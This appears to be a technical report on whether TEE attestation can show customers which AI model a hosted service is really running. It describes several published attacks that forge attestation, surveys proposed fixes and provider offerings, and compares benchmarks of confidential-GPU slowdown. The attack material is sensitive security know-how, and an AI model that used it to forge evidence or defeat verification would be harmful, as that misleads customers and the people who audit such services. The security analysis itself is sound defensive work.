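3. Intel certifies the new PCK and changes its published list, so that machines without the update have the status OutOfDate.
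4. Verifiers that reject OutOfDate machines also reject anything signed with the old keys.

TCB recovery fails if an attacker gets the secrets from which the chip derives every later key. AMD's SEV-SNP also ties its signing key to the firmware version, so that a flaw in old firmware shouldn't expose the key for new firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root seed for these keys from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, codenamed Milan. An attacker with this seed should be able to derive the key for any firmware version. A Milan machine's report that shows the latest firmware is then no longer good evidence that the machine has it.

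*Mior* (September 2026) presents another software-only attack, which lets a malicious hypervisor on SEV-SNP read and modify a confidential VM's memory or forge valid attestation reports. An operator can therefore sometimes forge evidence without opening the server.

Chip makers generally accept responsibility for software flaws but treat physical attacks differently. As an example of a software flaw, *SKYFALL* describes a way for privileged software to extract data from confidential VMs on AMD processors. AMD gave the flaw an identifier, CVE-2026-40671, in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

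### Attacks by someone with access to the machine

Researchers disclosed four physical attacks on server TEEs between September 2025 and September 2026. Intel (2025) confirms that two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, can reach SGX attestation keys. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended WireTap to newer servers. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest attack. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of server memory.

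| Attack | Systems affected | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX quotes that Intel's library accepted |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | On SGX, power to read and change enclave memory |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Forged SGX and TDX quotes with the status UpToDate |
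| DDRop, September 2026 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 | A valid TDX report with a false measurement |

Defenders of TEEs had often argued that such attacks needed expensive laboratory equipment, which one earlier estimate put at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts and say a hobbyist could do the same. The Ritual developer estimates in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that the attack takes about 15 minutes, while Schneier (2025) gives a figure of three minutes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which the machine's operator already has.

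TEE.fail describes using a stolen key to sign a TDX quote full of nonsensical measurements. The quote passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. The paper also describes running two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation using a GPU report from a different computer.

DDRop lets an attacker forge an attestation without stealing a key. The attacker starts a confidential VM running any software they like and replaces its recorded MRTD with that of a trusted program. The genuine TDX module then attests to the false value. The runtime registers can't reveal the swap, because hostile firmware can extend them with the expected digests. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this is the first attack of its kind to break the integrity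 of an up-to-date TDX system, while earlier ones only read data from it. The forgery works even in cryptographic integrity mode, the stronger of Intel's two memory protections. In the default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could also switch another customer's VM into debug mode, copy its memory and restore it so that its attestation looked untouched.

Revoking a stolen key helps only after someone notices the theft. The TEE.fail researchers set up a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine key, and Intel updated its revocation lists in November 2025 so that verifiers would reject the fakes. A verifier that kept using an older stored list would still accept them. Unlike the researchers, a dishonest provider would not announce what it was doing.

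### What the chip makers promise

Both chip makers put these attacks outside their threat models, the lists of attackers that a product should withstand. Intel doesn't plan to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM, and points out that it described the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for newer Xeon processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that microcode can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, so a software update can't fix these machines and they will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in service.

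The exclusions go beyond physical access. TDXRay, an attack published in 2026, lets a malicious cloud host infer sensitive data by watching how a confidential VM uses memory. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves the defence to developers of the software inside the TEE, and AMD's *TDXRay* classes the techniques as known and out of scope. The attack threatens the privacy of prompts more than the identity of the model, since the attacker observes the program without changing it.

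Intel advises relying parties to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected, but a standard quote contains no information about locks, guards or the building the machine is in.

### Whether guarded data centres are enough

Defenders of confidential computing answer that attackers can't easily reach the machines. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and the Ritual developer considers Amazon's and Microsoft's comparable. Anyone attaching a device to a running server would have to get it past all this, and several people would probably know. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer who worked on the company's firmware transparency, argues that no cloud company would order staff to steal from customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy the business.

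Critics reply that this protects customers from intruders but not from the operator of the hardware. Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, while the chip makers rely on the operator for physical security. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion among the ways to get physical access. The DDRop attack needs such access only once and briefly, after which the attacker can work entirely through software.

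Which side is right depends on who owns the machine.

The data centre argument is strongest when a model provider rents its servers from a separate cloud company. The provider could save on GPU time by substituting a model, but it has no physical access to the hardware, and the cloud company would gain little from helping. A small provider would need to bribe a technician or recruit the cloud company itself, and the savings would hardly justify the risk for either side.

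The customer still has to know that the server is in that cloud. The Ritual developer says anyone can run Google's published firmware on their own TDX server and get attestation that looks the same as Google's. A provider could buy a server, extract its key at home, and claim to be renting from Google. Azure and AWS include their own signatures in their evidence. Google Cloud offers its signature through Confidential Space, a service that runs customers' containers, but not in the ordinary TDX quote.

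The critics are right about providers that own their machines. Attestation can't settle whether a determined owner is cheating, because the owner has the server, the administrator's password and as much time as it wants, and a $159 device costs almost nothing compared with a GPU server. The main restraint on a large provider is fear of exposure. Its engineers would know, and customers might also notice, because a stolen PCK carries the identity of one machine. If thousands of customers compared their quotes, they could see that a single server was apparently answering an impossible number of requests. To avoid that, the provider would have to steal many keys. Attestation therefore still makes cheating a deliberate fraud that takes planning, rather than a quiet change of settings. It also still protects customers from outside hackers and from employees who can't get near the hardware.

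The worst case is an anonymous node in an open network, which anyone can join with a machine they keep at home. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep data private, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. They recommended that such networks stop admitting arbitrary machines. The GPU rental service that Patidar and colleagues describe has the same problem, because its repeated checks don't help if the owner can forge the attestation each time.

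The networks have largely accepted that attestation alone isn't enough. Secret Labs, the company behind Secret Network, said after TEE.fail that no data or funds were at risk because it had already introduced mitigations. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, said its BuilderNet system was unaffected because operators must use approved clouds. The TEE.fail researchers had attacked a BuilderNet machine in a laboratory, where BuilderNet's rules wouldn't allow a production machine to run. According to the Ritual developer, every network that published a response either already had admission rules beyond attestation or added them afterwards.

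### Proposed repairs

Most of the proposals add evidence about who has the machine. This lets the relying party choose whose physical security to trust, but it doesn't stop physical attacks.

| Repair | Whom the relying party has to trust | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | Whoever signs the endorsement | Draft format and working tools from Intel |
| Proof of Cloud alliance | Human witnesses | Early version in use |
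| Lists of approved CPUs | Whoever keeps the list | Some blockchain networks are introducing them |
| Memory encryption that doesn't repeat ciphertexts | The chip maker | Needs new processors |

Intel's proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement links a machine to a named owner. Every platform has an identifier, the Platform Instance Identity (PIID), which appears in its PCK certificate. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a short signed statement that the machine with a given PIID belongs to a particular owner, such as csp.example. The verifier compares this PIID with the one in the attestation evidence. If they match, the verifier tells the relying party who owns the machine and who signed the statement.

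This would stop the provider with one server at home. It could steal that server's PCK, but it couldn't change the PIID in a certificate that Intel signed, and no cloud company would have endorsed that PIID. The scheme doesn't help if the provider owns its machines and signs its own endorsements, because the customer then learns only that the machine belongs to the company under suspicion. The format allows the signer to be someone other than the owner, so an outside party, such as an auditor who inspects the data centre, could sign instead.

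In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel announced that Intel's first tool could only extract PIIDs. By July 2026 the company had open-source programs that create and check complete endorsements, the only implementations Bronk and colleagues list. Bronk and colleagues' format has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. They recommend shorter periods. If a machine changes owners, its operator should reset it, which creates a new PIID and makes the old endorsement useless. The Ritual developer knew of no equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.

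*Mind the Gap*, by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, uses **Proof of Cloud** to mean any cryptographic proof that a machine is in a known provider's facility. The paper compares Intel's scheme with Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), from Flashbots. DCEA adds a second chain of trust, from a TPM that the infrastructure's owner vouches for, and checks that both chains describe the same running system. DCEA can also show that the hypervisor is the expected one, which Intel's scheme doesn't attempt, but DCEA is harder to deploy.

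Both methods rely on the provider's inventory. A dishonest data centre operator could carry an endorsed server out of the building, and the server would keep passing verification until the endorsement expired or someone corrected the records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach therefore call such a proof a snapshot.

An alliance of blockchain projects also uses the name Proof of Cloud. Its members send people to confirm that a provider controls particular hardware. This avoids relying on the provider's signature alone, but someone has to check every CPU. When the Ritual developer reviewed the alliance, it had not deployed its planned cryptographic checks or continuous monitoring.

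**Lists of approved CPUs.** A relying party can accept only processors it knows are in secure places. Chuang and colleagues regard this as stricter than checking the location, because a new machine gets no secrets until someone adds it to the list. Secret Network lets machines on Azure join automatically based on Microsoft's signature, but other machines must be on a list or approved by a vote. BuilderNet combines attestation with a list of permitted network addresses, which Flashbots says would stop even an attacker with forged Azure evidence. A list is useful to a model provider's customer only if someone other than the provider keeps it.

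Only a better chip would reduce the need to trust the hardware's owner. WireTap and TEE.fail both depend on repeated ciphertexts in current servers' memory. Encryption that produced a different ciphertext each time would remove that weakness, but it wouldn't be enough to stop DDRop, which makes the processor accept old data as current. The processor would also need to check that the data are fresh, as the original SGX did.

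Cryptographic integrity mode, available since the fifth generation of Xeon Scalable processors, helps against attacks like Battering RAM but provides neither of these protections. Programmers can add random values to sensitive data so that the ciphertexts vary, though this uses extra memory, and Intel warns that it helps little unless the values change with every write. The Trustless TEE Initiative aims to build open hardware that regenerates its key from tiny physical differences in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. The Ritual developer expects this to take years.

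### The chip maker and the law

Even if a machine is perfectly guarded, the customer must still trust the company that made its processor. Intel keeps secrets that are fused into its processors, and its *Services to Meet Today's Heightened Security Demands* also describes a service that registers the root keys shared between the processors in one server. Intel, or someone who broke into the right systems, could certify an attestation key that had never been in a processor, and the customer could not detect this.

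No published evidence suggests that Intel or AMD has done so. They have little to gain from helping a provider save on GPUs, and discovery would end their confidential computing business. This is probably the least likely way to cheat by substituting a model. But because they could do it, handing verification to the chip maker adds less independence than it may seem to. NEAR AI (2026), a company that hosts models in TEEs, observed that the operator usually checks its own evidence, and moved this check to Intel's service. Intel then decides whether the evidence is valid instead of the operator, but the customer already had to trust Intel's keys.

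A government could also force a company to cooperate in secret. The Ritual developer gives the example of national security letters, US demands for records that typically forbid the recipient to tell anyone. The US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. A government that obtained both a cloud company's help and the chip maker's keys could defeat the TEE completely, though the developer calls the part about chip makers speculative. National security letters can demand only certain records, such as subscriber and billing details, so a demand for signing keys would probably need a different legal order. Glaze still sees value in confidential computing because it makes compelled disclosure of customer data "technically too expensive" in most cases.

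Customers can reduce their reliance on any one company, but the best method depends on what they want to protect. To check which model is answering, they can send the same request to several operators, preferably in different countries and with chips from different makers. One honest operator is enough to expose a discrepancy, provided customers allow for harmless differences between honest machines. However, using more operators weakens privacy, because each one that receives the prompt could leak it.

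## What confidential mode costs in speed

A provider that switches on confidential mode gets fewer tokens per second from the same GPUs. The measured loss ranges from almost nothing to about half, depending mainly on the software and the load.

Confidential mode slows a model mainly because moving data and commands into and out of the GPU takes longer. The model's arithmetic runs at almost the same speed. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, timed large matrix multiplications on a B300, a Blackwell GPU. The GPU performed 1,573.7 trillion operations per second in normal mode and 1,569.8 trillion in confidential mode, a difference of 0.2%.

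### Where the time goes

Encrypted transfers between the CPU and GPU are much slower than ordinary ones. For large transfers to the GPU, Yin and Wang measured 55.5 gigabytes per second in normal mode and 11.3 in confidential mode. A model's weights therefore take longer to load. Verma and Drean (2026) point out in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the slower transfers matter much less once the model is answering, because only a few kilobytes cross for each token.

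Waiting for these small transfers can add more delay than encrypting them. In each decoding step, the model adds one token to every answer it is working on, and the server program then copies the new tokens from the GPU. Normally the program prepares the next step while the copy finishes. In confidential mode it often has to wait for the copy, which leaves the GPU idle.

Confidential mode also makes each command to the GPU take longer, however much work the command starts. On a B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports 3.45 microseconds per command in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid, who ran these tests, work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential inference and so benefits if the overhead looks small.

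Traffic between GPUs slows down too. On four B200s, encrypting it cut its speed by 10 to 18% and raised the time for a short message from 3.7 to 14.5 µs. Encryption may not explain all of the delay, because Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 9 to 13 µs to each small exchange between H200s, which don't encrypt this traffic, and 10 to 15 µs between B300s. They attribute the delay to NVIDIA's closed firmware. Confidential mode on Blackwell also disables a feature that lets the switches between GPUs add up partial results, so the GPUs have to add them up themselves.

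### A decoding step with 181 commands

Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that imitates a decoding step for eight requests. The imitation model has 36 layers with five matrix multiplications each, plus an output layer, so the CPU sends 36 × 5 + 1 = 181 commands. At about 12 µs extra per command, confidential mode should add:

181 × 12 µs = 2,172 µs, or about 2.2 milliseconds

They then timed the step in both modes:

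| How the CPU sends the work | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate commands | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 3,714 µs |
| One captured graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 89 µs |

A captured graph records the whole sequence of commands so that the CPU can replay it with a single command. Using one reduced the slowdown from 141% to about 4%.

The calculation accounts for less than 60% of the time that confidential mode added to the separate commands. Asad and Grunseid describe 12 µs as a minimum, and they measured about 31 µs per command on a server with all eight GPUs in confidential mode.

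Real server programs seldom capture the whole step in one graph. vLLM, a popular open-source server, splits the graph at every attention layer, so it still sends about 185 commands per step. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and eight concurrent requests, its throughput on a B200 fell 33% in confidential mode, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step took about 2.3 milliseconds longer, close to what 185 commands would add at 12 µs each.

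Yin and Wang explain vLLM's losses differently. On a B300 with 128 requests, they traced nearly all the slowdown to small copies from the CPU to the GPU, which took 44 times as long as in normal mode. When they changed a setting so that vLLM finished each step's copying before it began the next step, throughput in the two modes differed by about 1%.

This result is hard to reconcile with a delay of 2 milliseconds per step for sending commands. But each step took about 27 milliseconds, so the CPU may have sent its commands while the GPU was still busy. On both accounts, changes to the server program can recover most of the lost speed.

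### The measurements compared

The studies don't all calculate their percentages in the same way. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by the throughput in confidential mode. As a share of normal-mode throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

Schambach and colleagues report a throughput overhead of 62.8% for single requests on an H200, falling to 35.0% for batches of 64. These percentages are probably relative to throughput in confidential mode, which would make the actual losses about 39% and 26%. A 35% loss for batches of 64 should have raised the time between tokens by about 54%, but they report a rise of 35.2%.

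The table gives every result as a share of normal throughput.

| Source | Hardware | Model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 3 8B | 1 request; 64 at once | 15.4%; 2.9% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama 2 7B | Increasing batch and prompt sizes | 7.5%, falling to 4.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral 7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
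| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3 30B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | Batches of 1; of 64 | About 39%; 26% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6 27B | 128 at once, default setting; changed setting | 21.5%; 1.2% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3 8B | 16 to 64 at once, unpatched software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5 72B | 1 to 32 at once, patched software | Under 1% |
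| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | 32 at once, long answers | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229B | 32 at once, long answers | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5 397B | 4 to 256 at once | 1.0–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Kimi K2.6 | 1 request; 32 at once | 48%; 30% |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of its 14 throughput results reached that level.

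### Why the figures differ

Much of the variation comes from how long a decoding step takes in normal mode. If confidential mode adds a fixed time to each step, then:

share of throughput lost = added time / (normal time + added time)

Cai and colleagues' results fit this well. With one request, a token took about 8.5 milliseconds in normal mode and 10.1 in confidential mode. With 64 requests, assuming they all advanced together, each step took about 66 milliseconds in normal mode and 68 in confidential mode. Confidential mode therefore added about 1.6 milliseconds in the first case and 2 in the second, even though the loss fell from 15% to 3%.

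Confidential mode slows faster GPUs by a larger percentage, because the time it adds doesn't shrink along with the arithmetic. Using the same model and software, Yin and Wang measured a speed loss of about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300.

The speed losses of 34 to 39% that Asad and Grunseid measured came from a small model on a fast GPU, with a version of the SGLang server program that hadn't been adapted to confidential mode. With 64 requests, each step took 5.5 milliseconds in normal mode and 8.3 in confidential mode.

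A patch moves the waiting to a separate worker thread so the main program can carry on. The loss then fell below 1% in the main test with the 72-billion-parameter model, though it reached 6.5% for one combination of long prompts and answers. Comparing these results with the smaller model's overstates the patch's benefit, since a larger model has longer steps anyway. But Asad and Grunseid also report that the patch cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching normal mode.

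Confidential mode works badly with some techniques that normally speed up a model. In speculative decoding, for example, the server predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them together, which requires extra exchanges between the CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the overhead of confidential mode on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

For the tests with several GPUs, Asad and Grunseid ran both modes on the same server and disks, changing only the GPU's confidential setting and the virtual machine's TDX protection. They also restarted the machine between runs, because an earlier run without these precautions had shown a 16% loss on a workload where the real loss was 2%.

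With eight GPUs, 1,024-token prompts and 32 requests at once, the speed loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. The GPUs exchange far more data while reading the prompt than while generating a single token, so a long answer spreads the slowdown from reading the prompt over more tokens. Because single runs varied by about two percentage points, Asad and Grunseid repeated the test with 2,048-token answers five times per mode in each of two sessions, and got median losses of 2.8% and 3.6%.

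Splitting the same model over four GPUs instead of eight halved confidential mode's speed loss to 1.5%, because less encrypted traffic passed between the GPUs. Four GPUs also delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so using eight would have been a poor choice even in normal mode. Verma and Drean saw the same pattern with Kimi K2.6 and unadapted software. With a single request, the model kept 59% of its normal throughput on four GPUs and 46% on eight.

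Larger batches usually reduce the percentage of speed lost, but they can increase it once patches have removed most of the fixed overhead. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found no measurable loss for up to eight requests and a 5.4% loss for 64. More requests mean more encrypted traffic between GPUs, and batching doesn't reduce the overhead per byte.

A provider with well-adapted software and Blackwell GPUs will probably lose between 1 and 8% of its throughput on long answers. With a 3% loss, it would need about 3% more GPUs to serve the same customers. With unadapted software and a 35% loss, it would need 54% more.

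The low Blackwell figures all come from companies with a commercial interest in the technology. NVIDIA makes the GPUs, while Confidential.ai, Phala (where Yin and Wang work) and Tinfoil (where Verma and Drean work) sell services that use them. But Tinfoil also published the highest losses in the table, which a company trying to understate the slowdown would have left out.

### Delays that users notice

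The first token also arrives later. Cai and colleagues measured an increase from 65 to 71 milliseconds for one request, and from 68 to 79 milliseconds for 64 requests. Wang and colleagues found larger increases of 22% for Mistral 7B and 28% for Qwen3 30B.

A server near its limit can slow down much more. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 30B reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, while in normal mode its throughput could still rise with more requests. At that load, the typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode. At 40 and 50 requests, when both servers were close to their limits, the difference was only 9.7%. A provider that planned capacity from the average loss could have too little at busy times.

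### Training, loading models and using CPUs

Training needs a lot of communication between GPUs. When Asad and Grunseid trained a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, each step took 15.8 seconds in confidential mode and 13.95 seconds without it, an increase of 13%. The increase was 11% for a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token. When they trained the first model with 8-bit arithmetic, the increase was 24%, because the arithmetic took less time and communication became a larger part of each step.

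Verma and Drean measured greater losses. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 18% on eight H200s and 21% on eight B300s when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights. It reduced throughput by about 30 to 32% when they trained only a small added set of weights, a method called LoRA. LoRA does less arithmetic per step but needs almost as much coordination.

Loading weights can cause most of the slowdown when one GPU serves several models in turn. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of an H100 that switched between three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher in normal mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31 to 41%. Once a model had loaded, it processed requests at the same rate in both modes.

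Better software also speeds up model loading in confidential mode. Yin and Wang cut the time for a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4, mainly by sending parts of the weights in parallel. They don't give a time for normal mode, so we can't tell how much of the original delay came from confidentiality.

Small models can also run on a protected CPU without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on a single processor and lost 5 to 6% of throughput with SGX and 6 to 11% with TDX. Using 2025 cloud prices, they found that a confidential GPU could cost up to twice as much per token as a TDX machine when it handled few requests at once. The CPU's price advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128 or with longer prompts.

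Spreading a model over two processors was much less efficient. TDX lost 12 to 24% of its speed, and SGX's overhead reached 230%, largely because the software placed data in the wrong processor's memory.

### Costs that remain unmeasured

Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long a confidential VM takes to start or to attest. Schambach and colleagues found that attesting a TDX machine and its H200 took an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs. Attestation would probably take longer in a real service, because their verifier ran on the same server, which removed network delays, and they had to skip part of Intel's quote check on their pre-production machine.

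Even so, attestation at start-up should add almost no time over a day of serving. Repeating a 1.16-second check every 72 minutes, as the GPU rental service described earlier does, would take less than 0.03% of the time. A service that produced fresh evidence for every connection would have to attest far more often, and none of these studies tested that under load. They also didn't time hashing a large model's weights or signing a receipt for each answer.

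The largest gap in the evidence concerns models that run across several servers. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier work in which data moved between confidential GPU machines at 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 between ordinary ones. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so data must go through the CPU and its slow encrypted channel. They didn't measure how much this slows down a model, so a provider whose model needs more than one server can't estimate the slowdown from the single-server results.

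## Which hosted model services offer attestation

Several small companies that host open-weight models give their customers attestation evidence, and the AI company Cohere began doing so for its own models in September 2026. As of December 5, 2026, ordinary customers of OpenAI's API couldn't get such evidence for the model that answered them, and there was no sign that Anthropic's customers could. Apple, Google and Meta use TEEs for AI features in their own products, mainly to keep users' data private.

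### Three kinds of assurance

Companies often call running a model in a TEE "confidential inference", but the term can refer to three different assurances:

- **Protection of the user's data:** the operator can't read prompts or answers.
- **Protection of the weights:** the model's owner can run it on someone else's machines without letting them copy it. The evidence goes to the owner, who releases the decryption key only to approved software.
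- **Evidence of which model ran:** the evidence goes to the user, who can check the program and weights behind an answer.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, treats protecting data and protecting model weights as independent goals. It treats letting users check the program as optional. Without that check, a service may still keep prompts confidential, but users have to trust the model's owner.

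A confidential VM that keeps no logs can stop anyone from reading a hospital's patient records or copying the model's weights, but the provider could still run a 70-billion-parameter model when the hospital paid for a 405-billion-parameter one.

Many providers also offer zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to keep prompts and answers after processing them. Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that customers have no evidence that the provider's software complies.

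### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises zero data retention to eligible API customers. It also previews Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across a customer's requests. The customer stores the content or holds the keys to it, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Neither measure shows the customer which model ran.

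On November 25, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was testing another product, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it processes prompts in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". The product was in alpha and had no published price, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI presents it as protection for data. It could also show customers which model ran if the attestation covered the weights and customers received the evidence, but it's not yet clear whether either is true.

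Anthropic has published a design but has not released a product. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the work as early research and says it's too soon to predict what features might follow. In the design, a small trusted program called the loader decrypts data and sends it to the accelerator, the chip that runs the model. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed after several engineers review them. A key server checks a TPM attestation of the loader before releasing the decryption keys.

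This design would protect both prompts and weights, but the evidence goes to the key server, not the customer. Anthropic is considering letting other parties run key servers, which would let outsiders check the software. Even then, the loader's measurement alone wouldn't show which version of Claude had answered, because the loader works with any model architecture.

### Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

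Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software appears in a public log. Google's Private AI Compute has a similar purpose, but *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design for such services, describes the security and privacy assurances of Google's service as difficult to verify.

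Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp probably comes closest to showing which model ran, because Meta puts hashes of its models in an outside log. The user learns that the model is one Meta has logged, subject to the attested TLS weakness described earlier. The service supports WhatsApp features, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to check a model behind an API.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon also rent attested machines to customers who run their own software. For example, Google Cloud offers confidential VMs with NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. One customer, Vertebrae, chose them because it needed hardware-signed attestation for both the CPU and the GPU.

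These rentals are separate from the companies' hosted model services, such as Google's Vertex AI, Amazon Bedrock and Azure's AI services, so an attestation quote from a rented machine is not evidence about a model behind one of those APIs. As of December 5, 2026, it was unclear whether Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta gave ordinary API customers attestation for the model that answered their requests.

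### How Cohere's encrypted Model Vault works

Cohere's Model Vault gives each customer a separate deployment of Cohere's models. On September 16, 2026, Cohere added an encrypted version at no extra charge (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The encrypted version runs in a confidential VM on an AMD or Intel processor, with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode.

The customer runs a program from Cohere, the OHTTP proxy, on its own machines. (Oblivious HTTP, or OHTTP, is a standard for encrypting requests that pass through intermediaries.) Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes the process:

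1. When the deployment starts, the hardware measures the firmware, kernel, server software and container policy. The GPU evidence covers its firmware and driver.
2. Software in the VM creates an encryption key pair. The private key stays in the VM, and the report data binds the public key to the attestation.
3. The proxy fetches the public key and confirms that the evidence matches an approved policy, which lists the expected measurements.
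4. If every check passes, the proxy encrypts the request with that key. The load balancer, which distributes requests among machines, sees only encrypted data.
5. An attested VM decrypts the request, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the customer.

The processor determines who does the checking:

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the CPU evidence | The proxy, on the customer's machine | Intel Trust Authority, Intel's online service |
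| Who checks the GPU evidence | NVIDIA's service, whose signed result the proxy checks | Intel Trust Authority |
| How the customer knows the evidence is recent | The proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches the key | Intel's signed token expires after a few minutes |
| Where the expected measurements come from | Signed policy releases in Cohere's public repository, Integritee | The same policies, which Intel also holds |

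On AMD machines, the customer relies on an outside verifier only for the GPU. On Intel machines, the customer relies on Intel's verdict, but can ask Intel for SGX quotes showing that the verification service ran unmodified code.

Kerner found it unclear whether the checks happen once at start-up or for every request. According to Cohere, the proxy checks the evidence before each session, and every answer comes with an attestation certificate. On AMD machines, the proxy signs the record of its own check, so an outsider who didn't trust the customer would have little reason to trust the record.

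Cohere's list of measured items doesn't include the model's weights, so a successful check may not show which model ran. The measured server software might hash the weights, but the customer would have to read the source code to find out.

Cohere describes the code as open source and reproducibly built, but at the September launch Kerner reported only that Cohere planned to open the full serving stack. A customer should therefore confirm that the source for its version is available and that rebuilding it produces measurements matching the attested ones.

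Cohere also writes the proxy and publishes the policies, so it could approve a harmful version of the server software and every check would still pass. But the signed releases would leave a public record that outsiders could inspect. As with any TEE, the customer has to trust the chip makers and the people who guard the servers.

### Smaller hosts of open-weight models

Phala is one of the longest-running of these services. Its *Secure, Privacy & Verifiable LLMs with GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter!* (2025) describes an endpoint from which anyone with API access can fetch a TDX quote and GPU evidence for a given model. Each answer comes with a signed receipt, and the evidence covers the signing key.

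Phala writes that the GPU's report can include hashes of the loaded model code, but the NVIDIA reports described earlier don't identify the model. The customer would have to check whether the VM's measurements cover the weights.

Phala's *Confidential AI Models* lists open-weight models from families such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, each with an attestation report and signed receipts. Phala also sells access to closed models. Its *OpenAI* listing for GPT-5.5 offers a "gateway report" as attestation, which can show which program forwarded the request but not which model OpenAI ran.

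Chutes runs models on GPUs that belong to many independent operators. Customers can download live TDX quotes, GPU evidence and the measurements that Chutes accepts, as Agar explains in *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*. The source code is public, but Agar says Chutes does not yet have reproducible builds.

The measured VM runs any container that Chutes has signed, so the customer has to trust whoever holds the signing key, as with MRSIGNER in SGX. Agar plans to record the programs that run inside the VM in a runtime register, which would identify them more precisely. Independent operators have physical access to their machines, so the hardware attacks described earlier are a particular concern.

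Tinfoil runs each model on a dedicated confidential GPU and advertises guarantees that customers can check cryptographically. Confidential.ai also sells confidential inference.

A service can supply all this evidence without establishing which model ran. Kang and colleagues audited six TEE-based inference systems and found nine recurring types of failure. In some cases, verification passed even though the model didn't match, nobody had checked the generation settings, or there was no evidence that the CPU and GPU had worked on the same request.

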